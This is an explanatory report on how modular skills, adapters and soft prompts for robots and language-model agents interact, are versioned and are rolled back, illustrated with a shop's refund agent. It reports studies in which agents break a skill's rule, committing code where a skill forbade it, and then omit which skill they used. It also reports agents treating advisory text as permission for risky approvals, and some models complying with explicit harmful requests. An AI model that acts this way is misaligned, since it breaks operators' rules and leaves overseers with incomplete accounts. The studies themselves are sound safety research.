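The four networks often solved the task but failed to keep it solved. Each attempt lasted 500 steps, and a clock passed control to the next network every 62 steps, regardless of what the robot had achieved. The clock replaced the termination condition that normally determines when a skill stops. When one network inserted the peg, control soon passed to another, which usually failed to keep the peg in place.

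To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues reran the same trained networks with one rule changed, so that whichever network was in control when the peg went in kept control until the end. The share of attempts in which the robot held on to the peg rose from 0.112 to 0.571, averaged over the four runs, and overall success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%. (The 0.112 is higher than the earlier 0.023 because this test used only the final version from each run.) Both measures improved in every run. The starting positions differed between the two tests, but an improvement this large and consistent is good evidence that the handovers caused most of the losses.

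This failure also shows how provenance can mislead. A log would have recorded which network was in control when the peg came out, and an engineer might have rolled that network back. The fault would have remained, because it was in the timetable for switching between skills. The shop therefore needs to version the switching code as well as the skills.

The result is much weaker evidence about modularity in general. The team's documentation described the four networks as covering separate phases of the task, such as approaching the hole and inserting the peg, but when they read the code, they found that each network had learned the whole task alone. The comparison therefore shows that cycling through four complete solutions on a timer works badly, on one task and with one learning method. It doesn't show how well a grasping skill and an insertion skill would work together if each had trained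 for its own part.

The study shows that networks with separate weights can still affect each other in use, because one network can undo another's work by moving the peg. It did not test whether replacing one network changes how the others behave. The planted regressions damaged all the networks at once, so the rollback results concern the whole set rather than a single skill.

### A safety filter that stopped the robot

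The design also included a safety filter that checked each movement beforehand and could change or block it. The earlier version of the paper reported that the filter eliminated unsafe actions with almost no downside. For the revised version, the team fed dangerous commands to robots on six simulated tasks. On the five single-arm tasks, the filter removed 98.2% to 100% of the violations.

The filter removed violations mostly by stopping the robot. A manually set forbidden zone lay in the middle of the workspace, and the filter added an 8-centimetre margin around it. Whenever the arm came within the margin, the filter replaced the whole movement with zero. It did this to 75% to 100% of actions, depending on the task, and no robot completed any task with the filter on. On the two-arm task, the filter removed only 34.9% of violations, partly because it tracked only the first arm.

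The success rates alone prove little, because five of the six tasks had no successes with or without the filter, and on the sixth the difference was one success in 50 attempts. The share of blocked movements is much stronger evidence. The original test recorded violations, blocked actions and delay, but not whether the robot finished its task, so a filter that blocked everything would have received a perfect score.

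A second error in the original code made matters worse. Instead of the arm's real position, the filter always received the same default position, which was inside the forbidden zone. Two simple checks would have exposed both errors: running a movement known to be safe through the filter, and comparing the position it received with the simulator's. The errors should be easy to fix, but Qin and colleagues make no safety claim for a repaired filter until someone shows that robots can still complete their tasks with it running. The filter never ran during training, so these errors don't affect the results for the gate or the rotating networks.

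### How companies usually release models

Most of these mechanisms have counterparts in ordinary software. Companies that release machine-learning models commonly keep a registry of versions and introduce new ones gradually. They may give a new version to a small share of users first (a canary release) or run it on real inputs without using its outputs (a shadow deployment). For retrained language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends setting the release thresholds before training starts, testing on at least 500 held-out cases, and requiring a gain larger than the normal variation between runs. The robot study tested each version with only 30 attempts.

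Not all of this transfers directly to robots. A website can send the next request to the old version, but a robot may be holding a vase when its skill fails. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues argue that the usual methods suit web services that keep no state between requests. They added checks on whether a new version still fits the robot's interfaces, safety rules and recovery procedures. In their simulations, shadow deployment revealed 40% of regressions that isolated tests had missed, and rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases where performance drifted after release. These figures deserve some caution because they predate the revision that overturned many of the same group's other results.

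A gate that checks only average reward could admit a robot that has got better at shelving but worse at stopping when somebody steps in front of it, much like a gate for text skills that checks only the total score. In their survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose that no update should be allowed to worsen a protected set of safety-critical skills, but they found no existing humanoid system that enforces this. They also found that many recent robots improve without any change to their main weights, for example through written corrections or a search for better prompts. They found that these changes take fewer resources to test and are easier to reverse.

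## How skills affect each other in a shared context

Two robot networks with separate weights can still disrupt each other by moving the same peg. Similarly, skill files stored separately affect each other through the model's context. The shop keeps its lookup, refund and notification skills in three folders, but the model reads all three descriptions when it chooses a skill. Once it has loaded several skills, their instructions appear in the same context, and the lookup skill's output becomes part of the refund skill's input. Editing or adding one folder can therefore change what the agent does with another.

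### Choosing from a growing library

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how often a model picks the right skill as the library grows. The libraries were artificial, each task matched exactly one skill, and the model had to answer with the name of a skill. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. For a library of $n$ skills, the results fit the curve

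$$\text{accuracy}\approx\frac{\alpha}{1+(n/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accuracy with few skills, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of that, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted $\kappa$ was 84 for one model and 92 for the other. With the shop's three skills, the curve predicts a loss of less than one percentage point.

Similar descriptions caused much of the loss in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models made no mistakes. When the 20 skills were ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them, accuracy dropped by 18 to 30 points. *SkillCoach* (2026) also found that near-duplicates harmed selection most and unrelated skills least. A new skill for goodwill payments is therefore more likely to be chosen in place of the refund skill than a new skill for counting stock is.

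Agents on real tasks fail differently because they can continue without using any skill. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) took 82 tasks from a public benchmark, kept the skills each task needed, and added irrelevant ones from a marketplace. The table shows the results averaged across three open-weight models.

| Irrelevant skills added | None | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
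| Needed skills that the agent loaded while working | 73.6% | 53.3% | 27.4% |
| Needed skills that the model picked when it only had to choose | 98.4% | 88.7% | 73.9% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | 51.6% | 49.4% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 extra skills, the agents loaded no skill in about half the runs and loaded an unneeded one in only about 7%. The same models could still find most of the needed skills when they only had to choose skills. The extra descriptions seem to have distracted the agents, since replacing those descriptions with placeholders of similar length on ten of the tasks raised the share of needed skills loaded from 18% to 63%.

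The success rate fell much less than the loading rate, since strong models often managed without the skill. But the shop cares about more than whether customers get their money. The refund skill also contains the shop's rules, and an agent that never opens it may pay the customer before the return has arrived.

Studies disagree about where the decline starts. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change from ten to 30. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to judge whether a skill was worth calling. The model's success rate was 24.2% with 18 listed skills, 25.4% with 38 and 21.4% with 68, and it almost never called the added skills. This was an easy test, because the added skills covered unrelated subjects. A fixed limit such as 20 skills is a rough guide at best, so the shop would learn more by checking how often its agent loads the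 refund skill before and after each addition.

### Two skills for the same job

Similar skills often end up together by accident because teams add skills to a project, individuals keep their own, and people copy whole collections at once. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed which skills Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would load in thousands of public projects. They estimated that nearly one in four installed skills were installed alongside another that did the same job.

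They then tested 312 pairs of such skills with three Claude models. Adding the second skill cut the share of runs that used the first by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. Task completion did not fall, but the agent sometimes dropped the first skill's rules. In one case, a project's skill for saving progress notes forbade commits to the project's version history. With a similar skill also installed, the agent committed the work and finished the task without mentioning which skill it had used. Of the 113 runs in which the second skill completely replaced the first, only one ended with a reply that named the skill the agent had used.

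On average, agents met a slightly smaller share of the first skill's main requirements, down 2.6 percentage points. The drop was 5.6 points for requirements that only the first skill contained. But even replacing the first skill entirely with the second would have lowered the share of main requirements met by just 11 points, because agents with only the second skill still met 46% of them, compared with 57% for agents with only the first. The average could also hide a serious loss if the one rule agents miss is to check the warehouse.

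Models can follow a skill less reliably when a competing skill is loaded with it. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) tested 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as writing commit messages and bug reports, with both files of a pair in the context. Each skill had six rules that code could check, and only one of the six directly contradicted the other skill. Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but only 61% to 62% when the competing skill was there too. Adding an unrelated skill instead made no difference.

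The models rarely combined the two skills. Each skill had three rules unrelated to the other skill. Depending on the model, 45% to 78% of outputs followed all three of these rules from one skill and none from the other. Suppose the shop's notification skill requires the refund amount and the payment date, and the shop installs a house-style skill that requires a greeting and an address for complaints. One email could easily contain all four, but these results suggest the agent might well follow only one skill.

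When two skills conflict, the order in which they are listed can affect which one the model follows. GPT-4.1 mostly followed the first one listed, while Phi-4-mini nearly always followed the second. If the shop's supplier replaced the model, the agent could start following the other skill without any change to the files.

The main cause was that the models copied the format of the worked example at the end of each skill file. Telling the models which skill had priority did not get them to follow the other skill's rules. A single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5 worked much better, and all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be followed together. But merging loses part of the benefit of separate files, because if the shop later wants to roll back only the house style, it has to produce and test a new merged file.

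### Instructions that get in the way

Skills can also worsen performance on a task even without a competing skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the tasks for the library-size study above, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without expert-prepared skills. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but performance got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks.

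Li and colleagues read the runs for the tasks that got worse and found three recurring problems. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, some displaced a better approach the model would otherwise have used, and some pointed the agent to software it could not debug. These explanations are plausible, but the losses are weak evidence that the skills did harm. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four fewer successes, which chance could easily produce somewhere among 87 tasks.

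The benefit also varied with the number of skills provided for a task. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Interference between skills could explain the smaller gain, but tasks with four or more skills probably differ in other ways too. A better test would vary the number of skills on the same task. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) came close to this by adding plausible but irrelevant skills while keeping the right one available. Accuracy fell as more skills were added, most sharply when the full text of every skill was in the context.

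Skills may help or harm less in software engineering. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found that 92 of 98 skills had no detectable effect, four helped, and two did harm. It attributes harm to surplus instructions, which can interfere when a task needs only a small part of a long skill.

In all of these tests, the relevant skills were chosen in advance. As *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out, agents in ordinary use have to choose from whatever skills are installed, often with memories of earlier work also in the context. The average gain in practice could therefore be smaller than 16.6 points.

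### Results passed from one skill to the next

Suppose the lookup skill writes "return approved" in its summary, meaning that the customer may send the item back. The refund skill then treats this as approval to pay. Both skills have followed their instructions, and each would pass its own tests, but the shop has refunded an item that the customer hasn't sent back.

Such mix-ups aren't inevitable. Banu (2026) reports in *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* that Ma and colleagues combined five coding skills without harm: finding a fault, editing the code, writing tests, reproducing a bug and reviewing the result. However, Ma and colleagues trained the skills jointly, which gave the model a chance to learn how they fit together. Skill files written by different authors don't get this joint training.

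Banu ran a very small follow-up with three of the five skills, written as prompts for a single model. It covered three bugs, with three repetitions of each, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Bug | Average of the skills used separately | Skills used in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Database security flaw | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Off-by-one error in page numbering | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Fault that depends on timing | 0.52 | 0.35 |

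Banu suggests that on the timing fault, which was the hardest, results from the earlier steps misled the later ones. That may be right, but three repetitions are far too few to establish either the gains or the loss. Splitting the work also didn't clearly help. The model averaged 0.96 when it handled the whole bug in one call and 0.77 with the sequence of steps.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested hand-overs more thoroughly. In their sandboxed scenarios, a later step could wrongly treat an earlier result as the target for an action, as a sign that something was safe, or as permission. In the target scenarios, harmful outcomes reached 33.6% when the agent combined skills and were close to zero when it used each skill alone. In the permission scenarios, advisory text from an earlier step raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%.

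The team designed these scenarios to expose the problem, so the rates don't show how often it arises in ordinary work. Still, the result on permission is uncomfortably similar to the shop's mix-up over "return approved". The advisory text contained no instruction to approve anything.

### Why safe skills can make an unsafe set

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why checking skills one at a time can miss unsafe combinations. They treat a skill as a set of capabilities and consider every order in which an agent could use some or all of them. An agent that installs a second skill can still do everything it could do with the first. So if everything the agent can do with both skills is safe, everything it can do with either one alone is safe too.

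The reverse does not follow, because the pair also makes new sequences possible. Take two skills with two capabilities each, none of them shared. Each skill alone allows four sequences, two with one step and two with two steps. Together, the skills allow

$$4+12+24+24=64$$

sequences of one to four steps. Checking each skill separately covers eight of these and says nothing about the other 56.

This argument is about what an agent could do. Its actual behaviour can become less safe when a skill is removed, because a skill may also restrict the agent. For example, the shop's refund skill may be safe only while a fraud-check skill is installed to hold suspicious refunds for review. Rolling the fraud check back to a weaker version could also make a safe set of skills unsafe.

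In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how many real pairs of skills might have this kind of problem. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and ran an automated check for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. When checked individually, 651 skills had none of these combinations. These skills form $651\times650/2=211{,}575$ pairs, and in 22.25% of them the two skills together had a risky combination that neither had alone.

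The 22.25% figure covers structural candidates, which are pairs with the capabilities to cause harm, not pairs proven to cause it. The shop's lookup and notification skills could well be a candidate, since one reads customer records and the other sends emails, even though the shop simply uses them to tell people about their refunds.

A human reviewer, with help from two models, checked a sample of 200 matches for real risks. Weighted to the whole set, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Because one pair can match several risky combinations, this percentage applies to matches, not pairs. With a further assumption, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, carry a real risk.

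Even those pairs cause harm only if a model uses them harmfully. In tests with explicit harmful requests, some models complied fully and others refused. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the models didn't comply because of the particular pair. The study gives good reason to check combinations before installing them, but it doesn't show that thousands of pairs are causing damage.

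### Keeping skills apart

The simplest remedy is to show the agent fewer skills. Liu and colleagues tried using a separate call to select at most five skills from the full list. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this raised the share of tasks solved from 38.6% to 51.6% and cut the average run from 1.97 million tokens to 0.55 million. The extra call took a median of 19 seconds. It also missed some of the skills that tasks needed, selecting an average of 1.78 out of 2.52. The shop can avoid that risk because its three steps always come in the same order, so the harness can load the right skill at each step.

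If two similar skills have to stay installed, the operator can decide in advance which one the agent should use. Yan and colleagues added a small program that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the other skill and directed it to the preferred one. The agent switched in 96% of cases.

Clearer descriptions also reduce selection errors. *Skill++* (2026) cut them from 200 to 62 by rewriting skills so that models could tell them apart. But a description written to distinguish one skill from another may need editing again when the other skill changes, which makes the two files less independent.

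A stronger form of separation is to run each skill in its own call or agent, with no other skill in the context. This prevents conflicts between instructions, and it can also keep trained soft prompts from interfering with each other. However, it takes more tokens and time. When Li replaced groups of three or four cooperating agents with a single agent that had equivalent skills, token use fell by 54% and running time by 50%, while accuracy stayed about the same on three benchmarks. Using about double the tokens and time seems reasonable for payments but perhaps not for routine emails.

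Separate calls don't prevent misleading results, since the refund call still receives whatever the lookup call produced. The shop could address this with typed hand-overs, in which a skill passes on a few named fields instead of free text. The refund skill might receive an order number, a list of returned items and a payment approval that only a member of staff can set. There would then be no field for the phrase "Return approved". This works only if code enforces the fields and nobody adds one for general notes. Like the type checks in SkillOps, typed hand-overs also wouldn't catch a refund of the wrong amount.

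### The cost of testing combinations

None of these measures shows that a particular set of skills works, so the shop also has to test skills together. A library of $n$ skills has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n-1$ non-empty subsets, so ten skills have 45 pairs and 1,023 subsets.

Runs in Yan and colleagues' study took about five minutes on average. With eight tests for each combination, testing all 45 pairs of the ten skills would take about 30 hours of agent time, and testing all 1,023 subsets would take about four weeks. Updating one skill would mean retesting nine pairs, or 512 subsets. These figures ignore the order in which the agent loads the skills, which can also matter. The shop's three skills form only three pairs and seven subsets, so it can test everything, but that becomes unrealistic long before the library reaches 50 skills.

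Testing only pairs is a sensible compromise, though it misses faults that arise only when three skills are combined. The joint tests described earlier for skill files also caught a smaller share of the extra regressions in groups of five than in pairs. A larger team could use its logs to find which skills its agent loads together and test those sets first. The capability check that Wang and colleagues built can help choose other sets to test, since it examines a whole installed set in under a millisecond.

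Another option is to remove one skill at a time from the full set. *SkillBrew* (2026) reruns a task without a particular skill, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two results. Testing ten skills this way takes ten extra runs per task, and each comparison directly tests what would happen if the shop removed that skill. However, the method can miss overlapping faults, because if two skills contain the same bad instruction, removing either one may change nothing, and both then look harmless.

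A test result holds only for the versions tested together, so the shop's record for each version of the refund skill should also list the other installed skills and their versions. Suppose a new goodwill skill starts taking over refund requests. Restoring last month's refund folder won't help, because nothing in that folder caused the problem. Removing the goodwill skill should fix it, at least in sessions that start afterwards, and the list would show when that skill was installed.

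## Adapters and soft prompts stored separately but run through one model

Suppose the shop's agent keeps skipping steps in its skill files, so the shop trains the lookup, refund and notification procedures into three adapters. Each skill still has its own file, and the agent no longer has to read and follow instructions. But every adapter alters the calculations of the same model, so one skill can still change what another does, and the shop can't find such conflicts by reading the files.

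### How an adapter changes a fixed model

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. If $x$ is the list and $W$ is one of these matrices, the result is $Wx$. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves $W$ as it is and adds the result of a second, smaller calculation:

$$\text{output}=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

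The matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the length of the output. Here $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536.

If the software keeps the two calculations separate, switching the adapter off removes the second term, and the model computes $Wx$ as it did before anyone trained the adapter. *WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats running without an adapter as the same formula with an update of zero. Switching the adapter off is a better rollback than the shop can get from a skill file, because it restores the model's calculations exactly and needs no test to confirm it. Loading last month's adapter also restores last month's calculations exactly, provided the underlying model is the same.

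Comparing two versions of an adapter is harder because different values of $B$ and $A$ can give the same product. For example, $BA$ is 6 if $B$ is 2 and $A$ is 3, but also if $B$ is 1 and $A$ is 6. The same is true of full-sized adapters, so every number in a file can change without affecting behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, remove nearly all of this ambiguity by rewriting each adapter in a standard form with the same product. The shop could also calculate $BA$ for both versions and compare the results. Either method shows whether the product has changed, but not how the change affects refunds.

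### When removal stops being exact

Teams often merge adapters into the main weights so that the model runs at its original speed. If the merge is plain addition, subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ later recovers the original weights $W$, apart from rounding errors. If two adapters have been added, subtracting one leaves the other in place.

Many merging methods do more than add adapters together, because sums of separately trained adapters often work badly. Some average the changes, while others discard small changes or resolve conflicts between opposing ones. Suppose the refund adapter changes a weight by +0.4 and the notification adapter changes it by −0.3. If the merge keeps only the larger of two opposing changes, the merged change is +0.4, and subtracting the refund adapter leaves 0 instead of the notification adapter's −0.3. If the merge averages them, the merged change is +0.05, and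 subtracting the refund adapter's full +0.4 leaves −0.35.

In both cases, the shop has to return to the original weights and merge again without the refund adapter, so it must keep every adapter it has merged. It may also need to mix the remaining adapters in new proportions. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) proves that separately trained adapters can work together after merging, and derives the best proportions for mixing them, which depend on the whole set of tasks. The proof covers simple linear classifiers whose tasks barely overlap, a much simpler case than a customer-service agent.

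Remerging can't fix a problem caused by the order in which adapters are trained. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and adapter A moves it to 1. Adapter B is then trained with A switched on and moves the weight to 1.5, so B contributes 0.5. Removing A now leaves the weight at 0.5, rather than the 1.5 it had when B was trained.

The subtraction is exact, but B was never trained with the weight at 0.5. If B's task needed the weight to be near 1.5, B will now fail, but if it needed only a small increase, B may still work. B might have learned a change of 1.5 instead if it had been trained on the original model. After removing A, the shop has to test B again and perhaps retrain it, or roll back both. It needs a record of which other adapters were active during B's training to know that this is necessary.

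### Skills that work alone and fail together

Training skills separately avoids this dependence on order, but it doesn't ensure that the skills work together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts. Each skill was a block of 20 rows of trained numbers, placed before the input of a fixed model. The tasks were simple, and a program could check their intermediate results.

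Six of the skills transformed strings of digits, for example by moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits in that result gives 66747328. The other six skills edited a record with a name, a city and a total, for example by putting the surname first or doubling the total.

The team compared applying a pair of skills in one call with applying them in two. With one call, the model received both blocks and had to produce the final result directly. With two calls, it applied the first skill, wrote down the result, and then applied the second skill to it.

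| Task | Model | Correct in one call | Correct in two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% is low mainly because one skill failed to train properly in one of three repetitions. Without that repetition, the figure is 98.1%, so weak skills don't explain the gap. If a developer had tested each digit skill alone on eight-digit strings with a pass mark of 90%, 70 of the 72 trained blocks would have passed, but every pair interfered.

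Two calls also give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helps. The written result seems especially useful for modularity, because the second skill receives a string of digits that a contract can describe. In a single call, there may be no such string for a postcondition to refer to.

### Looking for the cause

Part of the problem was the position of the first block. Shifting the input 20 positions further away, without inserting anything, suppressed 63 of 66 digit skills that had worked alone. The team therefore retrained the skills with random numbers or neutral text sometimes inserted into the prompt. On the smallest model, all 18 retrained blocks then worked despite such insertions and scored 100% alone, but median accuracy for pairs in one call was still only 0.3%.

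A trained block might also do damage just because it is long or contains large numbers. The team tested this by replacing the second skill with an equally long block of random rows whose numbers were the same size. On two of the four digit models, the first skill survived the random rows but not the trained ones in 25 and 23 of 27 pairs. On the other two, this happened in only 9 and 12 pairs, often because the random rows also did damage.

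The team also looked inside the model, copying internal activity from runs in which the first skill worked into runs in which it failed. This raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases on the three smaller models, but no single place in the network worked across cases. In all eight tests, measurements of individual skills failed to predict which pairs would interfere. For now, the shop would have to run the pairs to find the ones that interfere.

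One-call composition did work, at least when a skill was combined with operations it had been trained alongside. Before training the digit skills, the team had taught the models a few basic operations, such as reversing a string, and it then trained each new skill alongside most of them. The new skills combined with these familiar operations in one call at a median accuracy of 100%, in both orders and on all four models.

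The team also trained a new block to reverse strings, which the model could already do. The digit skills had never been paired with this block, and it suppressed the preceding skill in 16 of 18 cases, while the built-in reversal almost never did. So the failures depend on more than what the second skill does. The lack of earlier pairing doesn't fully explain them either, because the new block worked well with a built-in addition operation that it had never been paired with.

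### A new version that passes its own tests

In the most important experiment for version control, the team replaced one trained block with another that did the same job. They first retrained each digit skill alongside some of the other learned skills, whose blocks stayed fixed, and then tested the retrained skills with three kinds of partner. Every retrained skill and every replacement scored at least 90% on its own.

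| Partner in the test | Median accuracy, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Median accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The same block as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation left out of training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new blocks came from the same training recipe and starting values as the old ones and differed only in the examples sampled during training. This is like the shop retraining its refund skill on March's orders instead of February's. The new version might pass every refund test and still break the notification skill, which was trained alongside the old version.

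The new block isn't necessarily a safe substitute just because it produces nearly the same outputs as the old one when it runs alone. It looks like a good substitute by the earlier rule for safe replacement, which compares the states in which two versions can start and end, but that rule assumes that the next skill depends only on the state it receives. When two skills run in the same call, the other skill also depends on the block's particular numbers. The shop would therefore have to test the new block with each skill it runs alongside, and probably retrain some of them. Rolling back to the old block should restore the pairs that worked with it, but could break any skill that somebody has since trained alongside the new one.

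The drop was large, but the evidence is narrow. The team added the replacement test after seeing other results and ran it on two small models, with one training recipe and two new sets of blocks. In all the experiments, the team used artificial tasks and told the model which skills to use and in what order. They tested soft prompts rather than LoRA adapters, and didn't test an agent. The results show that good performance in isolation can be nearly worthless as evidence of how blocks will perform in combination. They don't show how often a retrained refund adapter would break another skill.

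Text seems to combine better than soft prompts. The team also wrote the record edits as skill documents with a procedure and two examples. With the 7B model, pairs of documents succeeded in one call 70% of the time, compared with 2% for pairs of soft prompts. The document pairs did best when the two edits affected different fields, and still did badly when both changed the total and the order mattered. Documents also give the model more information than soft prompts do, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

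### Repairing a pair

If two soft prompts don't work together, the obvious repair is to retrain one of them on examples of the combined task. *When Skills Fail to Compose* compared several ways to do this with eight examples per pair. The ranges cover the median results for the four digit models and exclude the repetition with the failed skill.

| Repair | Pair in one call | Edited skill alone |
|---|---|---|
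| Retrain one skill on the combined task | 4.0–52.3% | 1.2–23.0% |
| Also practise that skill's original task | 6.3–70.0% | 88.9–98.9% |
| Train a separate prompt for the pair | 9.3–69.0% | Unchanged |
| Train a connecting block between the skills | 0.7–15.7% | Unchanged |

Retraining on the combined task alone largely destroyed the original skill. A developer who tested only the repaired pair would see an improvement and release it. Adding practice on the old task prevented most of this damage but doubled the number of examples. With 64 examples of the combined task and 64 of the old one, 72 of 81 pairs on the three smaller models reached at least 90%.

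Even the successful repairs did little for skill pairs that weren't used in training. On the smallest model, the team repaired the second skill using several first skills, with 256 examples of each pair. Average accuracy was 90.4% on those pairs but 10.4% with a first skill left out of the repair, compared with 5.7% without any repair. If every ordered pair needs its own repair, ten skills could need 90 repairs.

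Practising the original task didn't protect every other use of the skill. After the first skill in a pair was edited, its accuracy fell by a median of 9 to 32 points, depending on the model, when it was followed by a built-in operation that does nothing. The edit doesn't affect prompts that leave out the edited block, because their calculation is unchanged.

A separate prompt for each pair seems the best of these repairs for easy rollback. It does about as well as retraining with practice, and the shop can undo it by deleting one file. Making two calls instead of one needs no repair but took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, so a repair is worthwhile only for pairs that the shop uses often. On the smallest model, retraining with 64 examples and practice saved enough time to make up for the training after about 283 requests served one at a time, or about 11,000 served in batches.

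### Switching adapters during a task

WeAct applies a similar separation to LoRA adapters in a working agent. Shi and colleagues trained three adapters for the model Qwen3-32B, covering planning, searching for evidence and writing the answer. The agent has one tool for loading an adapter and another for unloading it. Only one adapter can be active at a time, so the agent never combines their weight changes. The next adapter continues from the same conversation, so each stage passes on its work as text.

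In one version, the harness loads the adapters in a fixed order, and in the other the model chooses when to switch. Across eight sets of research questions, the fixed order averaged 45.5% and letting the model choose averaged 43.2%. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 42.8%, one large adapter with as many weights as the three separate adapters together gave 38.7%, and the best merged adapter gave 35.7%. The fixed order's lead over full fine-tuning is small enough to be due to chance, but its lead over merging is much clearer.

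Merging may have done badly because it makes the writing stage, for example, also run with the planning and search changes, which it was not trained to handle. In a separate test, even a plain sum of the three adapters, with nothing trimmed, fitted each stage's text less well than that stage's own adapter did.

This design makes updates easy to isolate. Shi and colleagues added a fourth adapter for writing code without changing the base model or the other three. Scores rose from 26.5% to 29.0% on one set of science questions and from 40.0% to 40.5% on another. The score on the general test GAIA rose by one percentage point, about one question out of 103. They also retrained the writing adapter, and the planning and search adapters stayed bit-for-bit identical. The retraining improved the writing adapter's reports by 2.4 and 1.2 points on two benchmarks with the fixed order.

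An adapter can still behave differently even if its weights haven't changed. Each adapter learned to continue from the text of earlier stages, so a new planning adapter could give the search adapter plans unlike those it was trained on. Shi and colleagues also note that adding adapters may change which one the model chooses, as with a growing library of text skills. The shop could avoid this second problem by running the adapters in a fixed order.

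Separate files also help only if each one holds a separate capability. When Shi and colleagues gave each of three adapters a random mixture of planning, search and writing examples, later training still eroded what the adapters had learned earlier. (Training on one capability can pull shared weights away from what another needs.)

### Letting new adapters read old ones

Running one adapter at a time prevents a new skill from building directly on the internal patterns an older one has learned. Li and colleagues designed READ to allow this in one direction. In a LoRA adapter, $A$ determines which patterns in the input the adapter responds to, and $B$ determines how it changes the output. READ connects the adapters with small matrices of trained numbers, called $G$. With an old skill 1 and a new skill 2, the total change to the weights is

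$$\Delta W=B_1G_{11}A_1+B_2\left(G_{21}A_1+G_{22}A_2\right)$$

The term $G_{21}A_1$ lets the new skill use patterns that the old adapter detects. A term $B_1G_{12}A_2$ would let patterns from the new skill act through the old skill's outputs, so READ fixes $G_{12}$ at zero. When somebody adds a skill, training adjusts only the new skill's row of $G$, which for a sixth skill is 21,504 numbers across the whole model.

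Adding a skill can still change performance on old tasks, because the model adds both terms in the formula for every input, including inputs for those tasks. Li and colleagues describe the old skills as preserved by construction, but this is true only of the first term. They therefore measured performance on old tasks too, and counted an addition as passing if the new skill closed at least half the gap between a simple average of the adapters and a refitted reference, while old tasks lost no more than 2 points on average and 5 on any one task. READ passed in 72 of 92 cases.

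READ's final models also compared well with merging. Over 32 sequences of added skills, they averaged 0.774 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best of fourteen alternatives in each sequence averaged 0.702. READ scored below the best alternative in eight sequences, all on BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. In those sequences, it mostly protected the old skills but didn't learn enough of the new ones.

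It is less clear that READ's advantage comes from the one-way rule. When the team varied the direction of the connections and the form of the adapters, all six variants scored within 0.017 of each other. READ also trains on examples from all the old and new tasks at every step, whereas most of the alternatives combine finished adapters without further training. The repeated training on old tasks may explain much of its advantage.

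With READ, how cleanly a skill can be removed depends on when it was added. The newest skill can be removed exactly, because adding it changed none of the earlier numbers. But if the shop deletes skill 1, skill 2 loses the patterns it was using through $G_{21}A_1$. The shop could keep $A_1$ and remove only the first term, but skill 2 learned its connections while that term was present. This is the same problem as with the weight left at 0.5. Li and colleagues tested adding skills but not removing them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

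### Leaving one adapter out of a merge

Adapters can overlap even when they are trained separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, worked with models that handle both images and text. They trained a separate adapter for each request to make a model forget particular information, starting each time from the same original model. They then merged the adapters for 20 requests but left one out, and tested whether the model could again answer questions about the information that adapter was trained to make it forget.

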